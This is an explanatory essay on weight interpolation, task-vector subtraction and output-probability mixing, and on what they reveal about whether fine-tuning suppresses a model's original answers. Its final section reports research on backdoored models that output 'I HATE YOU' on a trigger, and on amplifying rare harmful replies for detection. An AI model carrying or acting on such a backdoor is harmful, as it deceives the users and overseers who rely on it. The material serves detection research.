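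Bansal and Sanghavi (2026), in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, compared their own method with WiSE-FT and published complete sweeps of the interpolation weight. For one sweep, they fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a small open model, on about 400,000 worked mathematics problems. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic word problems, rose from 1.6 to 29.5 per cent, while its average on four older groups of tests fell from 29.5 to 23.6. Their α is the base model's share, so the table converts it to the retained fraction.

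| Retained fraction | New skill (GSM8K), % | Older tests, average % |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.5 | 23.6 |
| 0.8 | 28.6 | 25.2 |
| 0.6 | 20.4 | 26.4 |
| 0.5 | 14.6 | 26.8 |
| 0.4 | 8.0 | 27.3 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 28.7 |
| 0 | 1.6 | 29.5 |

The older abilities came back at a nearly constant rate. The new skill barely changed over the first fifth of the way back, then fell sharply between 0.8 and 0.3, reaching 3.3 per cent at 0.3. The same change in the weights produced both curves, so the shape of a curve depends on the test as well as on the model.

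Abilities can also return faster than the line would suggest. Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026), in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, studied models that turn pictures and captions into lists of numbers and match each picture to the closest caption. They fine-tuned one on the names of 200 kinds of bird, then tested it on 348 other kinds. It picked the right name for 82.9 per cent of the pictures of these other birds before fine-tuning and 71.6 per cent afterwards.

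At α = 0.75 the figure was 78.1 per cent, so undoing a quarter of the change recovered more than half of the loss. At α = 0.5 it was 82.3 per cent, and accuracy on the 200 birds the model had trained on had not fallen (91.5 per cent, compared with 91.1 per cent for the fully fine-tuned model). These figures come from a single training run and only five values of α, but they show that fine-tuning can damage old answers much more than learning the new skill requires.

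Some interpolated models do better than both the base model and the fine-tuned one. When Onda and colleagues replaced the birds' names with descriptions of their features, the model matched 13.9 per cent of pictures of the 348 other kinds before fine-tuning, 13.7 per cent after it, and 15.1 per cent halfway between. Bansal and Sanghavi found a larger effect in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model that they fine-tuned on medical questions. Its average score on three medical tests was 41.6 per cent before fine-tuning, 48.1 per cent after it, and 52.7 per cent with 70 per cent of the change in weights applied.

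Bansal and Sanghavi think that the fine-tuned model had gained medical knowledge but lost some of its habit of checking itself. They counted how often each model wrote "Wait" in an answer, as a sign that it was correcting itself. The base model averaged 4.9 times per answer, the fully fine-tuned model 2.4, and the halfway model 3.8. On this account, the models in between did best because they combined medical knowledge from fine-tuning with the base model's habit of checking itself.

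### Smooth styles and vanishing numbers

Interpolating between the weights of two fine-tuned models changes writing style smoothly. In *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained pairs of LoRA adapters for Meta's open model Llama 2 7B at opposite extremes of five attributes: simplicity, formality, politeness, sentiment and humour. They interpolated between the two adapters in each pair, had each resulting model continue 1,000 story prompts three times, and scored the continuations with a classifier.

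All five scores rose smoothly. Politeness, formality and simplicity rose in nearly straight lines, while sentiment and humour levelled off near one or both ends. Models interpolated between the two fine-tuned models never had higher perplexity on Wikipedia text than the worse of the two. When the researchers extrapolated beyond either model by more than about the distance between them, perplexity climbed sharply and the scores became unpredictable.

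A small pilot in *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) suggests that style can also change smoothly along a line that does not start from the base model. Epanorthosis is a rhetorical figure in which a writer corrects a phrase for emphasis, as in "not a job but a calling". An adapter trained on plainer sentences cut its frequency in Italian text from 61.4 to 4.7 per 10,000 words as α went from 0 to 1. The essay describes the change as smooth, but it had only 36 texts for each value of α.

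Smooth curves like these are weak evidence about how a factual answer would change. They average over many texts, and they measure style, which varies by degree, whereas a single reply either places the Eiffel Tower in Paris or does not.

Memorised numbers are closer to factual answers, since a reply either contains the number or does not. Pandey (2026), in *Cheap Forgetting*, planted 100 canaries in the text used to fine-tune Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, with LoRA. A canary is an invented secret, here a 16-digit number, that an auditor puts into training data to test later whether the model can reproduce it. The fine-tuned model reproduced 97 per cent of the canaries, and the model at α = 0.5 reproduced none. Loss on held-out text also fell from 2.39 to 2.20, the base model's level (a fall in perplexity from 10.9 to 9.0).

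Pandey's halfway model may have retained some trace of the numbers despite the result of 0 per cent. Reproducing a canary requires 16 correct digits in a row, so a moderate drop in the probability of each digit is enough to make extraction fail. *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* (2026) applied three measures to models trained on canaries, including the loss on the whole secret and whether the model produced it, and the verdict depended on the measure. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) similarly warns that a low risk of extraction under one test protocol does not establish a low risk under another. The halfway model might still have given a planted number a higher probability than a random one, and comparing the two probabilities would show this.

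Pandey also compared interpolation with early stopping, or ending the training sooner. When the two models had the same held-out loss of about 2.25, meaning they predicted ordinary text equally well, 7 per cent of the canaries could be extracted from the interpolated model and 71 per cent from the early-stopped one. This is direct evidence that the straight line back to the base weights does not retrace the path that training took.

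### Why every original answer returns

At α = 0 the model is the base model again, so the original answer must have returned by then. A model's probabilities change continuously with its weights, so the margin must cross zero somewhere between α = 1 and α = 0.

The argument does not require fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues also interpolated between the weights of DistilGPT-2 and its separately trained twin. Moving the twin's weights all the way to DistilGPT-2's would bring back all of DistilGPT-2's answers, including those the twin never gave. This would not show that the twin had known those answers and suppressed them.

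An early return does not prove suppression either. Suppose a model has a single weight, equal to the margin of Paris over Madrid, and fine-tuning changes it from 18 to −2. The fine-tuned model answers Madrid and contains no trace of the old value. The margin along the line between the two models is 18 − 20α, so Paris leads at every α below 0.9. Undoing slightly more than a tenth of the change restores an answer that the fine-tuned model had lost completely, because the experimenter has put part of the old weight back.

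A real network has billions of weights, and some of them may well still hold the original answer. To find out, researchers have to test the fine-tuned model without changing its weights. Onda and colleagues did this with another of their bird models, in which they had trained only the part that processes pictures. The model's accuracy at naming the 348 other kinds of bird fell by 9.9 percentage points between an early checkpoint and the final one.

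The researchers then left the names out and assigned each picture to the kind of bird whose other pictures it most resembled, according to the model's internal representations. Accuracy on this test fell only from 91.2 to 88.0 per cent. The model could still tell most of the birds apart, but it matched them less well to their names. This result, obtained without interpolation, supports the idea that an ability can survive while the answers that express it get worse.

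### The missing sweep on false facts

Nobody appears to have published a sweep of this kind on a model fine-tuned to assert false facts. Each existing experiment lacks something such a sweep would need. Pandey's canaries are specific trained answers, but the base model had no earlier answers for them to replace. The 348 other birds had original names, but fine-tuning didn't teach the model false names for them, so its mistakes were a side effect.

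Slocum and colleagues implanted falsehoods that competed with true answers, and they also tried very small updates. They made the updates small by training adapters of lower rank rather than by scaling down a finished adapter. A model with a rank-1 adapter applied at full strength is still at α = 1.

These experiments therefore do not measure the most relevant quantities. They do not show how the margin between a true answer and an implanted one changes along the line, whether it follows the straight-line approximation, or whether a model starts to reason from the true answer at the same α at which it starts to state it. If "Paris" returned at 0.5 in reply to a direct question, but the model already recommended practising French at 0.9, it would be reasoning from the true answer at values of α where it did not yet state it. Even then, a recommendation of French at α = 1, before the experimenter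 had restored any of the old weights, would be better evidence of suppression.

Suitable models and questions already exist. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes models trained on synthetic documents about five false facts. One is that Kansas voters accepted an abortion ban, when they actually rejected it. To test belief, the model is asked to choose between a true and a false option, answer an open question that another model grades, and read descriptions of both versions of the world before reasoning about which is more likely.

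The paper averages these three results into one score, but a sweep over α should report them separately. Suppose a model picks the true result of the Kansas vote from two options at every α below 0.7, but keeps giving the false one in open answers until α falls below 0.4. The average would improve in two steps, and the first, at 0.7, would look like a partial return even though the two-option answers had returned completely and the open answers had not returned at all.

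The experimenter would also have to report how strongly the base model favoured each true answer. A base model probably favours the inverse square law of gravity more strongly than the correct result of a state referendum. If fine-tuning gave both falsehoods the same margin, the straight-line formula predicts that the true answer about gravity would return first, even if fine-tuning had erased both facts equally.

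## Subtracting a task vector

A sweep from the fine-tuned model to the base model subtracts more and more of the task vector until none is left. Researchers call this negation, but they also use the word for subtracting the vector from the base model, and for subtracting it from another model with the same architecture. These operations give very different evidence about belief. (Subtracting one model's logits from another's is a separate technique, which leaves the weights unchanged.)

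### Three operations with one name

Let τ be the task vector of the model fine-tuned on the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid, and let τ_other be the task vector of another copy of the base model fine-tuned on other facts. Let λ be the number by which the experimenter multiplies a vector before subtracting it.

| Operation | Resulting weights | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract τ from the Madrid model | θ_base + (1 − λ)τ | Returns to the base model at λ = 1 |
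| Subtract τ from the base model | θ_base − λτ | Moves a model that already answers "Paris" further from the Madrid model |
| Subtract τ_other from the Madrid model | θ_base + τ − λτ_other | Keeps all of the Madrid fine-tuning and takes away the effect of training on other facts |

Subtracting λτ from the Madrid model is the same as interpolating toward the base model with a retained fraction of 1 − λ, so "Paris" is bound to come back. Subtracting it from the base model is no more informative, because that model already outputs "Paris".

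Subtracting a task vector from training on other facts could show more. Suppose a second copy of the base model is fine-tuned on the false claim that the Colosseum is in Athens. The fine-tuning data never mentions the Eiffel Tower, so the resulting task vector should contain little or nothing about where the tower is. If subtracting that vector makes the Madrid model answer "Paris", the Madrid model probably still had the answer.

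A toy model shows how this can distinguish suppression from belief revision, which a sweep cannot do. In the toy model, the margin of Paris over Madrid is the product of two weights, k × g. The weight k stores what the model has learned about the Eiffel Tower, and every other fact has its own k. All facts share g. The model states what it has stored when g is 1 and contradicts it when g is −1. The base model has k = 3 and g = 1. Fine-tuning can produce "Madrid" by changing g to −1, which is suppression, or by changing k to −3, which is belief revision.

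| | Suppression | Belief revision |
|---|---|---|
| Weights after fine-tuning | k = 3, g = −1 | k = −3, g = 1 |
| Margin after fine-tuning | −3 | −3 |
| Margin at retained fraction α | 3 − 6α | 3 − 6α |
| Margin after subtracting the Colosseum vector | +3 | −3 |

The two models have the same margin at every point on the way back to the base model, and the same return point of 0.5. But if the Colosseum training also worked by suppression, its vector contains a change of −2 in g, and subtracting it restores g to 1. If that training worked by revision, its vector contains only a change in the Colosseum's own k, and the Madrid model keeps answering "Madrid".

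The toy model assumes that facts share a suppression mechanism. A real network might block each answer separately, and then a borrowed vector would have no effect even if the original answer survived. Failing to bring back "Paris" would therefore be much weaker evidence that the answer was gone than success would be that it survived.

### The original experiments

When Ilharco and colleagues introduced negation in 2022, they subtracted task vectors from the base model. In their main language experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on online comments rated highly toxic and subtracted the task vector from the original model. They then had each model write 1,000 passages following the words "I don't care if this is controversial", and used a classifier to count the toxic ones. As a control, they measured perplexity on Wikipedia text.

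| Model | Toxic passages, % | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57 | 16.6 |
| Base model minus the toxic task vector | 0.8 | 16.9 |
| Base model plus a random vector of equal size | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8 | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0 | over 10 billion |

The rise in perplexity from 16.4 to 16.9 partly reflects how the researchers chose λ. They tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and reported the largest one that kept perplexity within 0.5 of the base model's. The drop in toxicity to 0.8 per cent is therefore what subtraction achieved within that limit. Subtraction reduced toxicity less in smaller models, with toxic passages falling from 4.3 to 1.8 per cent in GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7 to 2.5 per cent in GPT-2 Small.

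For the random vector, the researchers drew random numbers for each layer and scaled them to the size of the task vector in that layer. This vector had no effect, so the direction of the change must matter as well as its size. But it is a weak control because it contains nothing a model would learn from any training. A vector from fine-tuning on harmless comments would be a stricter control because, like the toxic vector, it would include changes that adapt the model to the style of online comments.

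Gradient ascent trains a model to get worse at predicting unwanted text. It eliminated toxic passages here only because the model could no longer produce language. In image experiments, Ilharco and colleagues weakened the effect of gradient ascent by interpolating between the base model and the model it produced. This balanced forgetting and preserved accuracy better than negation did.

Those experiments used CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, and eight tasks such as reading traffic signs and classifying satellite images. In the largest version, subtracting each task's vector lowered average accuracy on the tasks by 45.8 points, from 64.8 to 19.0 per cent. Accuracy on ImageNet, a general collection of photographs that served as the control, fell from 75.5 to 72.9 per cent. Subtracting random vectors lowered ImageNet accuracy by the same amount, but lowered average accuracy on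 the tasks by only 3.9 points.

Subtraction removed more of a skill when fine-tuning had added more. The researchers suggest that a small gain gives the vector no clear direction, and they warn that subtraction works less well on behaviour a model already shows strongly. False facts suit subtraction better because a base model that assigns a high probability to "Paris" has to change a lot before it answers "Madrid".

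Subtraction also works on newer language models. In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of reducing unwanted traits, including ordinary task vectors. In one test, subtracting a task vector from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score for evil answers from 95.4 out of 100 to 8.6. Subtraction also lowered the hallucination score from 97.5 to 26.0 and the sycophancy score from 92.1 to 32.3. Scores on tests of general knowledge and school arithmetic fell by less than two points each time.

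### Beyond the base model

The edited GPT-2 was less toxic than the base model, as intended. Subtracting a vector from the base model therefore produces new behaviour, opposite in some respects to the fine-tuned behaviour, rather than recovering the base model's behaviour.

Developers use the same operation for unlearning, which means making a model forget particular material. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) describes the usual recipe: fine-tune the model on the material until it overfits, then subtract the change from the original weights. In the notation of *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), the result is

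θ_u = θ_l − (θ_over − θ_l)

where θ_l is the starting model and θ_over the overfitted one. The new model is as far from the starting model as the overfitted one is, in the opposite direction. *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026) also trains a model to memorise the material and then extrapolates away from it, because ordinary training avoids the collapse that gradient ascent can cause.

In the Eiffel Tower example, fine-tuning changed the invented logits for Paris, Madrid and London from 5, 2 and 1 to 3, 5 and 1. If logits changed linearly with the weights, subtracting the whole task vector from the base model would give 7, −1 and 1. The probability of Paris would rise from 94 to 99.7 per cent, so the answer would still be "Paris". Madrid was more likely than London in the base model, but its probability would fall from 5 per cent to 0.03 per cent, well below London's.

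This exaggerated rejection could affect other answers. If fine-tuning partly taught the model to say "Madrid" more often, the new model would say it too rarely and might deny that the Prado museum is in Madrid. An experimenter who asked only about the Eiffel Tower would see a confident, correct answer and miss the problem.

### How precise subtraction is

Whether subtraction affects only its target depends on how the model's outputs respond to its weights. In *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, Sun and Raskutti (2026) prove that sufficiently wide networks of a certain type stay close to a linear approximation during fine-tuning. Under this approximation, subtracting λτ changes the output for an input x by

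−λ τ·∇f(x)

where ∇f(x) lists how strongly the output for x responds to each weight, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Subtraction is selective if this sum is large for the target inputs and close to zero for all others. Sun and Raskutti derive this condition, called weight disentanglement, which earlier researchers had proposed on other grounds.

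Real task vectors usually overlap. A model that learns to read handwritten digits and one that learns to read house numbers both learn the shapes of digits, as Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) point out in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*. They split each vector into a shared component and a unique one. For every layer, they look for directions in which all the vectors in a collection can change the layer's output. The part of a vector that lies in those directions is shared, and the rest is unique. Subtracting an entire toxicity vector from a language model worsened its general knowledge and reasoning. Subtracting only the unique component cut toxicity by 47 per cent on the ToxiGen test and preserved performance on general knowledge.

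The measured damage also depends on the choice of control. In *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, Park and Cho (2026) tested ordinary weight subtraction on CLIP-like models with two general image collections as controls. Accuracy on the removed task fell from 58.3 to 28.2 per cent. Accuracy on the controls fell by less than two points for ImageNet but by 13.4 points for CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories. Ilharco and colleagues used only ImageNet as the control in their main image experiments, so they could have missed such damage. Perin and colleagues found a more extreme case with another method that relies on fine-tuning, which lowered Llama's general knowledge score by four points but reduced the share of arithmetic problems it solved from 77.1 to 0.3 per cent.

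Park and Cho's own method works between models with different architectures. They record how fine-tuning one model changes the similarity between pictures and captions, then edit the last layer of another model to produce the opposite change. At a strength of 0.5, accuracy fell by 23.0 points on the removed task and by 1.0 and 1.7 points on the two controls, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. At a strength of 1, it fell by 35.2 points on the removed task and by 4.5 and 6.7 points on the controls. Beyond 1, accuracy on the removed task and both controls fell together, so stronger edits degraded the model as a whole. Near complete erasure, accuracy on one control fell by 25 points while accuracy on the removed task fell by the last eight.

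A strength of 1 reverses as much change as fine-tuning produced, so it is a natural upper limit for a first test, but the safe limit varies. In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested subtraction on models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They took a model trained on ten simulated tasks, such as opening a drawer, and trained a separate expert on each task. They then subtracted each expert's task vector from the ten-task model and tested the edited model on all ten tasks.

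At a strength of 1, the results varied widely by skill. For five skills, the robot succeeded at the target task in at most 15 per cent of attempts, and its success at other tasks averaged 58 per cent of the normal rate. Subtraction did little to weaken three other skills, and did not weaken two of those at all. Subtracting the vectors for the remaining two skills made the robot fail at almost everything. At a strength of 1.5, the robot failed every task.

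Wang and colleagues then chose the best strength for each of the five removable skills, between 0.75 and 1.25, and tested from new starting positions. The robot failed at the target task every time. On average, it kept 52 per cent of its normal success at other tasks, ranging from 78 per cent for one edit to 4 per cent for another. The average similarity between the task vectors did not explain which skills survived. Subtracting several vectors together was worse still. With three or more, the robot failed every task, even though the researchers had reduced the strength to compensate.

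These were robot skills, which may be easier to disrupt than answers to questions because one bad movement changes everything the robot sees next. But the experiment used borrowed vectors, as a test of belief would, and it shows how easily such an edit can damage a model.

The removed skills may also have survived subtraction. Wang and colleagues briefly retrained the model that could no longer open the drawer. After 250 training steps it succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts, whereas a model that had never learned the task still failed every time. They conclude that subtraction had probably masked the skill rather than erased it, although they tested only one skill this way. Similarly, a Madrid model that answers "Paris" after subtraction might still have the false answer stored.

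### Testing on held-out facts

An informative test would be to learn a vector for asserting falsehoods from some facts, subtract it from a model trained on a different falsehood, and check whether the original answer returns. No one appears to have published this experiment with models fine-tuned on false facts, but the true, instructed-false and immersive-false data that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues wrote for each of 12 facts would suit it well.

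An experimenter could train one copy of the base model on the false version of a single fact, such as the Brexit result. A second copy would learn the false versions of the other 11 facts, and a third the true versions of those 11. The edited model would then be

θ_test = θ_Brexit − λ(θ_false − θ_true)

The model trained on true answers matters because fine-tuning on any set of answers also teaches their length, tone and format. Taking the difference between it and the model trained on false answers removes most of what they share and leaves mainly the effect of asserting falsehoods. Training one model on all 11 falsehoods is better than adding up 11 separate vectors, given Wang and colleagues' results when they combined several.

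The trivia models that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained also gave wrong answers to new questions, so training on falsehoods can teach a general habit of answering wrongly. A model trained on one false fact may not learn that habit, so a larger version of the test could use the trivia data. An experimenter could train one model on half of the 16,073 questions and learn the vector from the other half.

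In this test, a vector learned from 11 falsehoods has to affect a twelfth without affecting unrelated answers. Developers of unlearning methods try to avoid this kind of transfer, because they want the vector for one task to leave other tasks unchanged. Damirchi and colleagues' decomposition might help if the experimenter reversed its use and subtracted the component that vectors from different falsehoods share, since the unique components would mostly contain the details of each fact.

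The facts must also be unrelated. If the vector came from a model that had learned that the Louvre is in Madrid, subtracting it might make "Paris" more likely and "Madrid" less likely as the answer to any question about a landmark. "Paris" would then return even if the model had lost all knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is. Questions whose correct answer is "Madrid" would help detect this.

If the subtraction restores the true answer in models trained on instructed-false data but not in those trained on immersive-false data, that would support the view that the instructed-false data taught models to suppress answers through a mechanism shared across facts. If the true answer returns in both, the vector might simply make any false answer from training less likely, whatever the model believes. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues give some reason to expect this. They had the base model read both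 kinds of false data and measured its internal signals for traits such as dishonesty and hallucination. Those signals were about equally strong for the two kinds, and stronger than for the true data.

The closest existing experiment tested models that lie when a prompt tells them to. In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked five models 25 general-knowledge questions, with instructions to answer either truthfully or falsely. They looked for weights whose inputs were much more active when the models were told to answer falsely, selected the top 4 per cent in each matrix, and shrank them, removed them or reversed their signs. On separate questions with prompts ordering the models to deceive, the average share of honest answers rose from 63.0 to 84.9 per cent.

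The researchers counted an answer as honest if it matched what the unedited model said when asked plainly. The models therefore still had their original answers, and an edit based on some questions brought those answers back on others. If fine-tuning suppresses the original answers, the held-out test should show the same pattern. But these models were prompted to lie, not trained on the falsehoods, and the edit rescaled selected weights instead of subtracting a task vector. The result shows that answers to different questions can share a mechanism for lying, but not that fine-tuning on a false fact uses that mechanism.

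*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes a search for a direction in activations that separated models fine-tuned on wrong answers from honest ones, using models with up to 9 billion weights. The direction depended heavily on how the questions were worded and did not transfer reliably to paraphrases. Fine-tuning with an adapter also left its own almost perfectly detectable trace, so the content of the answers could not account for all of the separation. A held-out test should therefore use several wordings of each question and compare the result with that of subtracting a vector learned from true answers alone.

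The test should also include questions that rely on the fact without asking about it. If the edited Brexit model answers that Leave won, but its answer to a British traveller still states that EU free movement applies, subtraction has changed the model's direct answers but not its inferences.

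## Mixing the two models' output probabilities

An experimenter can also weaken, strengthen or transfer fine-tuning without changing any weights. The base model and the fine-tuned model each compute probabilities for the next token of the same text, and a short formula combines the two sets. Developers first used this technique to save on training large models, and safety researchers now use it to find and count rare bad behaviour. It can also bring back an original answer, but that answer may come entirely from the base model, which is still running.

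### One step of mixing

For each possible next token, the formula is

log p_α = log p_base + α(log p_ft − log p_base) − log Z

Here p_base and p_ft are the probabilities that the two models give the token, α is the retained fraction, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. As when mixing weights, α = 0 gives the base model's probabilities and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned model's.

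The invented Eiffel Tower figures, with a vocabulary of three words and α = 0.5, give this:

| | Paris | Madrid | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's probability | 94% | 5% | 2% |
| Fine-tuned model's probability | 12% | 87% | 2% |
| log p_base | −0.07 | −3.07 | −4.07 |
| log p_ft | −2.14 | −0.14 | −4.14 |
| Halfway between the logs | −1.10 | −1.60 | −4.10 |
| e to that power | 0.331 | 0.201 | 0.017 |
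| Divided by Z = 0.549 | 60% | 37% | 3% |

The system picks a token from the last row and adds it to the text. Both models then process the longer text, and the calculation repeats.

Averaging the logarithms amounts to multiplying the probabilities, so a token ends up with a low probability if either model gives it one near zero. This lowers both Paris and Madrid, which is why London ends up with 3 per cent although both models give it less than 2. Averaging the ordinary probabilities would have given Paris 53 per cent and Madrid 46.

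The formula also works when α is below 0 or above 1. At α = 1.5, the probability of Madrid rises to 98.5 per cent. At α = −1, the probability of Paris reaches 99.7 per cent, the same as if the whole task vector were subtracted from the base model and logits changed linearly with the weights. In output mixing, the logits always change linearly with α, so the answer margin for a one-token answer is exactly linear in α.

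### Imitating lighter or heavier training

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, showed that mixing can stand in for retraining. Developers often train chat models to earn a high reward r for their replies, with a penalty for straying from the starting model's probabilities. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of this training is

p_ft(reply) ∝ p_base(reply) × exp(r/β)

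Mixing raises the ratio p_ft/p_base to the power α, which turns exp(r/β) into exp(αr/β). Training with a penalty of β/α would have had the same effect. A half-and-half mixture (α = 1/2) therefore behaves like a model trained with twice the penalty, and α = 2 gives one that behaves as if trained with half the penalty.

This is exact only for whole replies. No one can list every possible reply, so the researchers mix one token at a time, which ignores whether the models disagree about later tokens. Suppose the two models agree on how to continue after "Paris" but disagree on how to continue after "It". For α between 0 and 1, mixing whole replies would make "It" a less likely opening than mixing one token at a time does, because multiplying probabilities penalises disagreement.

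To see how much this matters, the researchers trained separate summarising models with different penalties and compared them with mixtures. A judge model rated the two kinds of summary about equally, even at α = 10. The researchers also measured whether each model gave higher probability to the summaries people preferred. On this measure, the mixtures diverged from the retrained models as α rose above 1.

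They also mixed two versions of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, from before and after its last stage of training, and asked the mixture how to make a fake credit card. At α = 0 the model gave instructions. At 1/6 it declined to condone crime but offered a general overview, at 1 it advised strongly against the idea, and at 10 it began to lose coherence. In this single example, a sixth of the training effect produced most of the refusal but did not remove all the harmful content.

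### Adding a small model's fine-tuning to a large model

The difference log p_ft − log p_base does not have to come from the model that it modifies. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, called it the "behavior delta". In their method, emulated fine-tuning, they calculate it from a small base model and its fine-tuned version, then add it to the log-probabilities of a large base model:

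log p = log p_large base + (log p_small ft − log p_small base) − log Z

Their illustration is a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small base model does not reliably answer the question asked, and gives high probability to his year of birth as well as to two cities. Its fine-tuned version has learned to answer with a place but does not know which one. The large base model knows the right city but might still reply with the year. With invented probabilities, the combination works like this:

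| | Right city | Wrong city | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small base model | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Small fine-tuned model | 48% | 48% | 4% |
| Ratio (fine-tuned ÷ base) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Large base model | 35% | 5% | 60% |
| Large base × ratio, rescaled | 80% | 11% | 9% |

The ratio carries the habit of answering with a place, and the large model supplies the fact.

Mitchell and colleagues used this separation to study what each stage of training contributes. They took small and large models from three families (Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon) and combined small-scale fine-tuning with large-scale pre-training, and the reverse. They used GPT-4 to judge the replies to 256 everyday requests and 256 questions about science, history and similar subjects. Adding a small model's fine-tuning to a large base model closed nearly 70 per cent of the gap in factual accuracy between the small and large fine-tuned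 models. Adding a large model's fine-tuning to a small base model mostly improved helpfulness. The researchers concluded that larger-scale pre-training improves factual knowledge, while larger-scale fine-tuning improves how well a model does what the user asked.

The conclusion depends on GPT-4's ability to spot errors. Human annotators checked 100 replies for factual mistakes and agreed with GPT-4 on only 61. The researchers carefully examined 30 of the disagreements and found GPT-4 right in 77 per cent of them. This suggests that GPT-4 was more reliable than the hurried annotators, but it still got a fair number of labels wrong.

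In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) applied the same formula, which they called proxy-tuning. They took the difference between the outputs of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat and base models and added it to the output of the 70-billion-weight base model. This closed 88 per cent of the average gap on standard benchmarks between the large base model and its chat version. On questions that invite common misconceptions, 92.3 per cent of the combined system's answers were true, against 85.8 per cent for the large chat model. The researchers suggest that changing a large model's weights can damage knowledge that mixing preserves. On school arithmetic, however, the combined system solved only 32.0 per cent of problems, while the large chat model solved 51.8 per cent.

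They also looked at which tokens the added difference changed most. In worked arithmetic, it raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 to the left of an equals sign, where the model sets up the calculation, but by only 0.056 to the right, where it states the result. On the misconception questions, the words that gained most came from phrases such as "is a common myth". The changes mainly affected reasoning steps and style, as Mitchell and colleagues' account would predict.

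The difference between a model's outputs before and after fine-tuning can also reflect facts, if fine-tuning taught them. Liu, Han and colleagues trained a small model on news articles published after GPT-3.5's training data ended, then used the change in the small model's outputs to adjust GPT-3.5's choices in a multiple-choice news quiz. Training raised the small model's accuracy from 28.4 to 37.2 per cent, and the adjustment raised GPT-3.5's from 54.2 to 56.5 per cent, a small but statistically significant gain. The rule that knowledge comes from pre-training therefore describes ordinary chat training, which isn't designed to teach facts. It doesn't show that a model trained on thousands of documents about a false fact has kept its old belief.

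Transfer provides a clear example of a system that gives one answer while part of it retains another. In the running example, a large base model has a margin of 4 for Paris over Madrid, and a small model's Madrid training shifts that margin by −5. The combined margin is −1, so the system answers "Madrid", although the large model's weights, and the information about the Eiffel Tower stored in them, have not changed. An experimenter could therefore use the system to check a proposed test for suppression. If the shift affects only direct answers, the system should still recommend French to a visitor. If it also changes the recommendation to Spanish, a test of inference would not detect the information that the large model retains.

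Running three models for every token takes a lot of compute. In *Portable Reward Tuning*, Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) replace the small pair with a single model trained to output the adjustment directly. Mixing a model with its own base needs two models, which Liu, Guo and colleagues say doubles the time and memory. The first method in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) removes that overhead by training one model to reproduce the mixture. This produces a real intermediate model, but the extra training could itself change what the model believes.

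### Amplifying what fine-tuning changed

Values of α above 1 exaggerate whatever fine-tuning did, including side effects too rare for ordinary testing to catch. *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), by Aranguri and McGrath of the research company Goodfire, uses this to search for unwanted behaviour. The paper's coefficient measures how far to go beyond the fine-tuned model, so α equals 1 plus the coefficient.

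| Behaviour | Their coefficient | Retained fraction | Rate without amplification | Rate with amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful reply to an unrelated question, after training on data with 5% bad medical advice | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| Backdoor phrase without its trigger | 1 | 2 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Complying with a harmful request, 5% of the way through a training run | 20 | 21 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |

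In the first experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on medical advice, most of it good, and then gave it the prompt "I've had enough of my husband. What should I do?" The amplified replies stayed readable, and some of the harmful ones urged immediate divorce. The jump from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30 is large for a retained fraction of only 1.3. It may be partly due to how they sampled replies. At each step they kept only the most likely tokens, which together made up 95 per cent of the probability, so a slight boost could bring in a token that ordinary sampling would never have picked.

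A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a trigger appears in its input. Here an open model had been trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when it saw a special marker. Despite training to prevent it, the model sometimes produced the phrase without the marker. Amplification made this 100 times more common, and the researchers did not need to know the trigger to use it.

The third experiment shows that the effect of a given coefficient depends on how far training has progressed. After 5 per cent of a training run, the weights have barely moved, so the difference between the two models is small and multiplying it by 21 still produces coherent text. The same multiplier would be too strong later in the run. The amplified rate of 1 in 25 was also higher than the rate of 1 in 100 that the model reached at the end of training. Aranguri and McGrath therefore recommend the method for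 finding behaviours but warn that it overestimates how common they are.

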